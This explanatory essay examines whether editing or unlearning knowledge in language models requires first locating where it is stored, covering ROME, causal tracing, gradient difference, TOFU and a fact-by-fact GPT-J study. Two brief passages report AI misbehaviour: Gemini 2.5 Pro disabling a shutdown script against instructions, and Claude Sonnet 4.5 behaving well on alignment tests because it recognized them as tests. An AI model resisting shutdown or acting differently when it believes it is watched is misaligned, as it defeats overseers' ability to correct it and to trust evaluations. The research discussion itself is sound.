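# Whether Editing and Removing Knowledge in Neural Networks Requires Locating It First

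## What a targeted change to a model's weights involves

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, as the AI company Thinking Machines noted in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). During training, an optimizer adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text to improve the model's predictions, but nothing in the process marks which weights relate to Seattle, nerve agents, or a private person who once appeared in a news story.

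A weight intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model's weights, intended to alter one fact, skill or behavior and leave the rest alone. A developer might make one because a fact is wrong or out of date, because someone has invoked a legal right to be forgotten, or because a company wants to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the offending text would solve the problem, but it costs far too much for a large model, so developers alter the model they already have.

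There are two broad ways to make a targeted change to a model's weights. One starts with localization, identifying the parts of the model that hold or produce the knowledge, and then changes only those parts. The other lets an optimizer change any of the weights and judges the result by the model's behavior. Whether the second approach can work without localization is an old dispute by the field's standards, and following it requires some knowledge of what is inside the model.

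### Layers, blocks and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this movement of information as the basic action of an attention head. The MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

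Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds something to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention block and $m$ that of the MLP block. To compute its part, the MLP block adds the attention block's contribution to the incoming vector and rescales the sum. If $z$ stands for the rescaled sum, then

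$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,z),$$

with $\sigma$ the nonlinear function, and $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$ the layer's two matrices of weights. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every block reads from it and writes to it, and whatever one block has written stays there unless a later block removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

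Because all layers add their output to one sum, a later layer can reinforce or cancel what an earlier layer added. A change in the model's answer could therefore, in principle, come from many places. The weights are the same for every input, while activations (the vectors above and the intermediate values inside the blocks) exist only while the model processes a particular text. Knowledge that persists from one prompt to the next must be in the weights, but many localization methods examine activations, so drawing conclusions about the weights from their results takes a further argument.

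### What counts as a piece of knowledge

Researchers mostly represent a single fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written $(s, r, o)$. In Meng and colleagues' example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being located in a city, and the object is Seattle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle".

The triple is useful mainly because it shows what to vary when testing an edit. Rewording the relation should produce the same answer. Swapping in a neighboring subject tests whether the edit has spilled over. For an edit to Paris, that subject could be Marseille, which is also in France. The triple also has limits, because Meng and colleagues found that their method edits facts in one direction only. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark,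 so altering both takes two edits.

Targeting a body of knowledge, such as everything about a person, requires a collection of examples. The standard terms are "forget set" for examples of the knowledge to be removed and "retain set" for examples on which the model should stay the same. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, trained models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors while remembering the rest. Because the authors were invented, the researchers knew exactly where the model's information about them came from.

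### One problem with two targets

Editing means replacing one stored association with another, so that the Space Needle is in Paris, say. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge. The two have largely separate literatures, but Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, show that they share a form. Write $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to possible answers to a prompt $x$. Let $Q^+$ be the prompts whose answers should change and $Q^-$ the prompts whose answers should not. The new weights $\theta'$ then have to satisfy

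$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, q_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \eta \quad \text{for } x \in Q^+,$$

$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for } x \in Q^-,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are tolerances. The only difference between editing and unlearning lies in $q_{\text{target}}$. For an edit, it favors the new answer. For unlearning, it is neutral, with the old association gone and nothing in particular put in its place.

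What "neutral" should mean is less obvious than it looks. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, give a strict definition. Let $A(D)$ be the distribution of weights that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, let $D_f$ be the forget set, and let $D_r$ be everything else. An unlearning procedure $R_A$ achieves exact unlearning if

$$R_A(D, A(D), D_f) =_d A(D_r),$$

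that is, if the result has the same distribution as a model that never saw the forget set. Such a model is not blank on the missing subject. It guesses, using whatever else it knows, and some of its guesses will be good. Liu and colleagues point out that a model which suddenly does no better than chance on a removed task, when related tasks it still remembers ought to help, gives away that someone removed something. So "as wrong as possible" is the wrong target, at least where privacy is the aim. For a large language model the right one is hard even to check, since the comparison calls for the very retraining that nobody can afford. *TOFU* gets around this because the invented authors enter only in a short final stage of training, which is cheap to repeat without some of them.

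### The general update, and gradient difference

In practice the two constraints become two penalties, and the optimizer looks for weights that keep their sum low:

$$\min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta'; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta'; D_r) \quad \text{with } \theta'_j = \theta_j \text{ for every weight } j \text{ outside } S.$$

The first term is a forget loss or an edit loss. For an edit, $D_f$ holds the statements to rewrite. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, grows as the model drifts on the retain set. Without the condition on $S$, this is the objective that *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for language-model unlearning in general.

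The set $S$ is the support, the set of weights that the intervention is allowed to change. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, write each step of the restricted optimization as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k P_S u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the direction the optimizer would take, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $P_S$ sets to zero every part of the step that falls outside the support. If $S$ is the whole model, this is plain optimization. If $S$ is small, someone had to choose it, and localization is one way of choosing. Even an editor such as ROME, which computes its change to one matrix in one layer by a formula, fits the pattern as a case with a very small support.

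Gradient difference is the simplest instance for unlearning. Maini and colleagues write its loss as

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(D_f, \theta) + L(D_r, \theta),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, averaged over tokens and examples. Normal training moves the weights downhill on this loss. The minus sign sends them uphill on the forget set, while the second term pulls them back down on the retain set. For every forget example it processes, the procedure draws one retain example at random.

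The weakness comes from the logarithm in the loss. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and one in a million gives 13.8. Because the loss has no upper limit, the optimizer can always gain by making a forgotten answer less likely, whereas the retain loss can never fall below zero. Later methods address this. Negative preference optimization, for example, pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses gradient difference as a baseline, with every weight free to change by default.

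In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to remove its knowledge of ten invented authors. Its answers about those authors got much worse, but so did its answers about the other invented authors. Answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about general facts hardly changed. Losing knowledge or ability that the intervention was not supposed to affect is called collateral damage, and here it was worst for the knowledge closest to the target. A retain set helps, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) observes that no retain set can cover everything the original model knows. This is a good reason to measure the damage on other data, as *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) does with an independent test set.

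Many interventions use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the adapted matrix is $W_0 + BA$. The developer can merge the product $BA$ into the original matrix after training. LoRA restricts the form of the change to a matrix but does not determine which matrices to change.

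### Storage, support and verdict

Discussions of targeted changes to a model's weights tend to confuse three questions. The first is a factual question about which weights hold the knowledge. These weights are the storage site, whether or not a localization method identifies them. The second is a practical question about which weights to change, called the support. Choosing the support means guessing which weights will give the best result when changed. The third question is what counts as a good result and how to test for it.

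*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the common assumption that one should find the component responsible for a behavior and then edit that component. The paper calls this assumption reasonable and then tests it. It could be wrong, because editing a different component might also change the behavior.

Qian and colleagues tested both whether a method could find where a fact was stored and whether that was the better place to intervene. They put synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, through parts of the network they had chosen, so they knew where each fact was stored. The localization method found these sites with an AUROC of 0.981 (1 means that the score ranks every true site above every false one, and 0.5 is chance). But the storage site matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 targets. Changing an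 added LoRA component worked better than changing the original weights in 35 of the 36 cases, so if the facts were split about evenly between the two, as the paired design suggests, agreement had to be near half. The result therefore shows only that, in this setup, changing the LoRA component was better almost regardless of where the fact was stored.

Whether knowledge counts as removed depends on who will have access to the model. Liu and colleagues state their definition for an adversary who can read the weights, then give a looser version for one who sees only outputs. Similarly, behavioral tests examine only what the model produces, while parameter-level tests examine its weights or internal activations. A model can pass a behavioral test through suppression, where it stops expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot behind a company's interface,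 but it offers little protection if anyone can download the weights.

### What a good intervention does

Researchers ask four things of an intervention: that it works, that it generalizes to rephrasings, that it spares everything else, and that it lasts.

For edits, Meng and colleagues turned the first three into scores with a dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements. They used false ones because a model may already half-favor a true correction, which makes an edit look easier than it is. An edit works if the model now gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. It generalizes if the same holds for reworded prompts, and it is specific if neighboring subjects keep their old, correct object. Hase and colleagues use a graded version of the first test, the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

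$$\frac{p_{\theta'}(o_{\text{new}} \mid s, r) - p_{\theta}(o_{\text{new}} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{\theta}(o_{\text{new}} \mid s, r)}.$$

An edit that takes the new answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores about 0.95.

None of these scores means much alone. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on each new statement, once without restriction and once with a limit on how much any weight could change.

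| GPT-J | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on rephrasings | Old answer still wins for neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

Both versions score almost perfectly on the edited prompt. But after the free version, the new answer outranked the old, correct one on nearly nine in ten neighboring prompts, up from about one in six before the edit. The capped version failed on about half of the rephrasings.

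The person making an edit partly decides how far it should generalize. If a model is edited to treat Lyon as the capital of France, then, as Luo and colleagues note, it should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in France's capital. A test that expects all facts about the Eiffel Tower to stay unchanged would count that correct inference as damage.

Unlearning is harder to verify because there is no single right answer to look for. Maini and colleagues measured how strongly each model favored true answers over false ones on the forget set, then used a statistical test to compare the results with those of a clean model, which had never seen the removed authors. Even with only two authors to forget, the test distinguished the models produced by all four baseline methods, including gradient difference, from the clean model.

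The requirement that a change last is the easiest to overlook, because every score discussed so far is measured on the day of the intervention. After that, developers update models and users fine-tune them. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that with conventional unlearning methods, tasks that an image-recognition model had unlearned could resurface while it learned later ones, an effect they call task relapse. Language models may not behave the same way, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also warns that gradient-based methods do not guarantee complete removal. In relearning tests, researchers briefly retrain an altered model and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, including parts that the retraining did not cover.

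## The arguments for locating first and for optimizing directly

The dispute over how to change a model's weights is part of a larger one about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to break a trained network into components whose functions a person can understand. If that worked, a developer could remove a fact by looking up the components responsible for it and changing them. Most people who argue about this publicly write about AI safety in general, and only part of what they say applies to changing weights. They disagree less about that part than the titles of their essays suggest.

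### Changing the source

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known optimist about looking inside models. Single neurons in a language model mostly respond to several unrelated concepts, but a tool called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that once researchers have found a feature, they can strengthen or weaken it. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will also let developers work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

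Golden Gate Claude is evidence that a located feature can control behavior. But turning up a feature changes the model's activations as it runs, not its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about weight interventions. Researchers are also far from locating every feature. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model at the time, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the researchers had found perhaps 3 percent.

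In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho of Goodfire wants tools that trace problems to their root causes and "make surgical edits to robustly fix them", as a programmer would with a debugger. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. Ho's example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had noticed before release that something felt off, but they could not trace that impression to a specific change inside the model. Ho also argues that interpreting neural networks should be easier than biology, since researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment as often as they like.

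Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the practical case for locating first in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new flaws, whereas a fix confined to the responsible components should preserve everything else. They imagine developers using such fixes for routine maintenance but concede that the technique is "not yet fully practical".

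*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most specific argument that the location of a change matters even if the model's answers come out right either way. On its account, some components look a fact up and later ones put it into the form that the prompt calls for. Changing the later components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where another prompt format may still reach it, whereas changing the lookup keeps the fact from getting there.

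If models work like this, changing a fact at its source should have four benefits. The change should hold when someone rephrases the question, because every phrasing draws on the same source. It should leave unrelated knowledge intact, because that knowledge comes from other sources. Brief retraining shouldn't bring the old fact back, because nothing is left to reconnect. And an inspector would know which weights to look at.

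Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), gives another reason for locating first, one that doesn't depend on how a particular network is wired. Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, compares an unexplained fix to toggling vaguely relevant settings until broken software runs again. The fix may work today, but without knowing why it works, a developer can't tell which later change will break it. This matters a good deal for weight interventions, which have to last. However, the argument is for understanding the mechanism, which requires much more than a list of suspect weights.

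### A network with three weights

A very small network shows what is at stake. It multiplies an input $x = 1$ by a weight $u = 2$ to get a hidden value, $h = 2$. Two readouts use that value. Readout A multiplies it by $a = 3$ and readout B by $b = 1$:

$$h = ux, \qquad y_A = ah = 6, \qquad y_B = bh = 2.$$

Suppose the developer wants A to stop giving its answer. Setting either $a$ or $u$ to zero will do it.

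| | Hidden value | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set $u$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting $u$ to zero removes the value from both readouts, while setting $a$ to zero only suppresses it, because the value is still there and B still uses it. A test of A alone gives 0 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

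Which of these is better depends on what B is for. If A answers a dangerous question in English and B answers it in French, silencing only A leaves the French answer available. If B is a harmless use of the same knowledge, removing the source causes collateral damage. The developer can't tell from the weights which case applies. The toy network also shows that two of the promised benefits can conflict. A change at the source reaches every phrasing because it reaches every use, including the ones worth keeping, so it spares other knowledge only if that knowledge doesn't share the source.

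The relearning argument requires a second fact, represented by another input that feeds the same hidden value through its own first weight of 4. When only this input is on, the hidden value is 4 and A outputs 12. Setting $a$ to zero makes A output 0 for both facts. If someone then retrains $a$ on the first fact alone, it returns to 3, and A outputs 12 for the second fact again because the second input's first weight still holds the information.

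If the two first weights are set to zero instead and the whole network is retrained on the first fact, only the first fact comes back, because the retraining data supply it. The second fact's input is zero throughout the retraining, so its weight receives no gradient and stays at zero. This is why relearning tests check facts that were not in the retraining data.

All of this depends on how the example was built, with a separate weight for each fact upstream and a shared readout downstream. Guo and colleagues think factual recall in real models works roughly this way. Whether they are right, and whether anyone can reliably find the upstream part, are empirical questions.

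### Many places, or no place

Skeptics doubt that real networks are so neatly organized. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott regard large models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect following neurons to work better. They suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across the network to isolate, and that a model's operations may not rest on a tidy set of human concepts.

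The evidence from Hendrycks and Hiscott that bears most on localization is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. A similar problem would make a weight intervention fail, because the intervention has to keep working when the format changes. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, that appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset.

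They also rely on the finding that models often keep much the same overall behavior after researchers delete entire layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could lose a layer, and a thousand obscure facts with it, without any visible change in its general behavior. They also doubt that anyone could reduce a file of several terabytes to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They are probably right, but a developer who wants to remove one fact needs to know where the model stores it and doesn't need a summary of the whole model.

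Even Gao's optimistic argument gives reason to doubt that behaviors have compact locations in existing models. In 2022, researchers traced one simple behavior in a language model to a circuit (a set of connected components) with more than two dozen attention heads, and they left the MLP blocks unexplained. Gao's team has since found circuits with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviors of similar complexity, but in new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models, but that is still a guess.

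A separate objection is that a developer doesn't need to know where a fact is stored, even though it may have a definite storage site. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits may succeed in unexpected layers because one layer can cancel what another wrote to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In the toy network, a new component that adds −6 to readout A would silence it without changing any of the three original weights.

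An optimizer may also reach the source of a value without being given its location. Suppose it adjusts $u$ and $a$ only to reduce the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}y_A^2$. At the start, the slope of the loss is $y_A a = 18$ for $u$ and $y_A u = 12$ for $a$, so both weights fall and $u$ falls faster. If the steps are small, $a^2 - u^2$ stays at its starting value of 5, so $u$ ends at zero and $a$ at $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. This removes the value at its source, but it also removes B's answer.

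If we add a retain term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_B - 2)^2$, the loss also penalizes any change to B. The total loss can then reach zero only if B still gives 2, which requires a nonzero hidden value, so A can output zero only if $a$ is zero. The change in the loss alone makes the same optimizer suppress the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who favors direct optimization would conclude that the effort should go into deciding which behaviors should change and which should stay. The objection from those who favor locating first is that the loss can cover only the uses the developer thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

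### Judging by results

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team write "Just do what works". They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, trying the simplest methods first, and comparing more elaborate methods with them.

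The team's own experience was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but better reconstruction turned out to have little to do with how useful they were. The results on practical tasks, including unlearning, were poor. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. But it thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for the purpose, and this applies to someone who already has a forget set.

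One of the team's cases shows that a fix may require neither locating anything in the network nor changing its weights. While solving math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. However, a conflict between instructions is easier to correct than a stored fact, and a prompt doesn't protect against an attacker who can write a different one.

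Orgad and colleagues similarly want interpretability methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning, and they note that these simpler methods often win on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's record is better than its critics allow. One of Potts's examples is causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model and has improved steering through those internals. Steering and removing knowledge are different tasks, however, so success at one may not carry over to the other.

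Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that judging a method by its results is only as reliable as the tests used, and that optimizing too hard for a stand-in task means fitting its quirks. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss real deception. An unlearning procedure scored on one style of question runs the same risk. They also describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the internal direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent. The pragmatists therefore accept looking inside a model, but object to assuming in advance that it will help.

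### How far the two sides disagree

Amodei's argument doesn't require anyone to locate knowledge before changing it. Amodei compares interpretability to an MRI scan that a doctor takes before prescribing a drug and again afterward to see whether the drug worked. The drug corresponds to ordinary training. Amodei warns against training directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then lose their value as an independent check. A developer could follow this advice by optimizing every weight in the model and inspecting the result.

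Hendrycks and Hiscott favor studying and controlling a model's internals through representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They report having used it to make models unlearn concepts with both civilian and military uses. They would set a safety objective and enforce it on these patterns without first working out which component does what.

The 2026 replies bring the two positions closer together. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath of Goodfire proposes using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, training on math solutions written in pirate slang teaches a model both the math and the slang, and McGrath would like to keep only the math. McGrath says that the obvious method, finding the model's direction for pirate talk and deleting that part of every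 update, fails because the model learns to express the concept another way. This is a considerable concession from a company committed to looking inside models. If training can get around a blocked direction, a small part of the model chosen by localization may not contain everything the developer hopes it does. McGrath instead proposes working with the optimizer, using methods that change what training pushes the model to learn. To keep an independent check, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another.

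McGrath also notes that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so a map made beforehand can become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) raises the same problem for localizations that stay fixed while the weights change. It also describes WAGLE, a method that falls between locating first and optimizing directly. WAGLE scores each weight by its influence on unlearning, balanced against the model's usefulness. It therefore uses the optimizer's own objective to choose which weights to change, rather than searching for where the knowledge is stored.

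Researchers still disagree about whether knowledge in ordinary models has a source upstream of most of its uses, whether current methods can find that source, and whether changing it gives better results than training the whole model with a well-designed loss.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a chosen site doesn't show whether that site was necessary, whether another would have been better, or whether editing works better where the localization signal is stronger. Wang and Veitch (2025) argue in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a fair test has to compare the best possible intervention at each site, since a poor intervention can make a good site look useless. The edited sites should also be similar in size, and collateral damage should be compared between interventions that remove the target knowledge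 equally well.

Under those conditions, the case for locating first predicts that:

- The more strongly a localization method points to a layer for a particular fact, the better an edit to that layer will work for that fact.
- The best intervention at a located site will beat the best intervention at a random site of the same size.
- A change at the source will hold in formats that the intervention never used, such as multiple-choice questions, and the old answer will be hard to recover from the model's activations.
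- After a change at the source, retraining on some of the removed facts will not bring back the others.
- A change at the source will do less damage to neighboring facts than a change to the whole model.
- In a model where researchers know the storage site because they put the knowledge there, intervening at that site will work better than intervening elsewhere.

The case for optimizing directly predicts that:

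- Many different sites, including random ones, will allow interventions about as good as those at the located site.
- With a broad enough forget set and retain set, optimizing all the weights will match or beat a localized intervention, even on tests that played no part in the optimization.
- If ordinary training spreads knowledge widely, deleting the highest-ranked weights will leave much of it recoverable, while deletion will work far better in models whose training confined the knowledge to designated weights from the start.

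## Editing facts in GPT-J at layers where they are not stored

In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better in the layers where localization indicates it is stored. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they found almost no evidence that it does. They knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. GPT-J is tiny by current standards, but this result started the dispute over localization, and researchers who work on editing still cite it.

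The study tested causal tracing, which locates a fact, and ROME, which edits it. Meng and colleagues had introduced the two methods together a year earlier.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how far each of a model's internal vectors can restore a correct answer after the subject's name has been scrambled. The researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researcher records every vector. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer, which cuts GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The restored run uses the same noise, but the researcher replaces the noisy vector at one token and one layer with the clean one, then lets the model finish. If "Seattle" becomes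 likely again, that vector carried enough information to produce it.

Write $v_{(t,\ell)}$ for the clean vector at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $s_{\text{noise}}$ for the scrambled subject. Then

$$\text{tracing effect} = p_\theta(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p_\theta(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

To compare facts, Hase and colleagues divide this by the probability lost to the noise, $p_\theta(o_{\text{true}} \mid s, r) - p_\theta(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$. A score of 0 means restoring the vector did not change the probability, and 1 means it brought back all of the original probability. If a restored vector raised "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462, the score would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

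Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, MLP blocks had a much larger peak effect than attention blocks (6.6 points versus 1.6). The researchers measured these effects by restoring ten neighboring blocks at a time, because restoring one block's output had almost no effect. So even at its best, the method could only narrow the location to a range of layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

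### ROME's rank-one edit

Tracing works on activations, and an editor has to change weights. ROME gets from one to the other by treating the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches $W$ when the model reads the last token of the subject, averaged over about 50 short random texts placed in front of the name. The value $v_*$ is the output that would make the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". No weight has changed up to this point. A formula then produces the new matrix:

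$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Of all matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, this one adds the least squared error on the old keys.

A case with two-number vectors shows what $C$ does. Let the first output favor Seattle and the second favor Paris, and take

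$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the start $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, which is Seattle. The 9 in $C$ means that ordinary text uses the first entry of the key much more heavily than the second. Now $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9, 1)$, its product with $k_*$ is $10/9$, and $\Lambda = (-1.8, 1.8)$. Therefore

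$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -1.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix maps $k_*$ to $(0, 2)$, which means Paris. Another Seattle landmark with the key $(1, 0)$ used to give $(1, 0)$ and now gives $(0.8, 0.2)$, so it stays in Seattle. Without $C$, the same calculation would have sent it to Paris. The edit instead moves the rarely used key $(0, 1)$. The edit is "rank-one" because both rows of the change are multiples of $(0.1, 0.9)$.

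The formula does not determine which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose the layer from traces averaged over many facts, and the default for GPT-J became layer 6. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used tracing to choose a range of layers, 4 to 9 in GPT-J. Their editor, MEMIT, works upward through the range. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. After they inserted 10,000 facts this way, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7 percent of them.

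Edits in the traced layers worked, and Meng and colleagues also tested other layers by running ROME throughout GPT-2 XL. Averaged over facts, edits generalized best around layer 18, close to where the average trace peaked. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores its facts. But the two averages can peak in the same place even if, for each individual fact, the best layer to edit differs from the layer where the trace peaks.

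### Comparing the two fact by fact

Developers usually want to change a particular fact, and in GPT-J the traces of particular facts peak in layers throughout the network. Many peak in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that MEMIT edits. Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether those facts were harder to edit at layer 6 and easier to edit at the layers where their traces peak.

The researchers took about a tenth of CounterFact, the dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues had built, and kept only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because a fact can't be located in a model that hasn't learned it. About a third qualified, which left 652. For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), always starting from the original model, and recorded the rewrite score. They also traced each fact, restoring five neighboring MLP blocks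 at once and keeping the largest effect at any token. Each fact therefore had a rewrite score and a tracing effect for each of the nine layers.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict rewrite scores from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8 percent.

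The 94.7 percent attributed to choice of layer mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, layer 28, where their reported regression errors imply a score near zero. This is because ROME changes what an MLP block outputs at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention block remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At the other layers nearly every edit succeeds, so little variation is left for tracing to explain.

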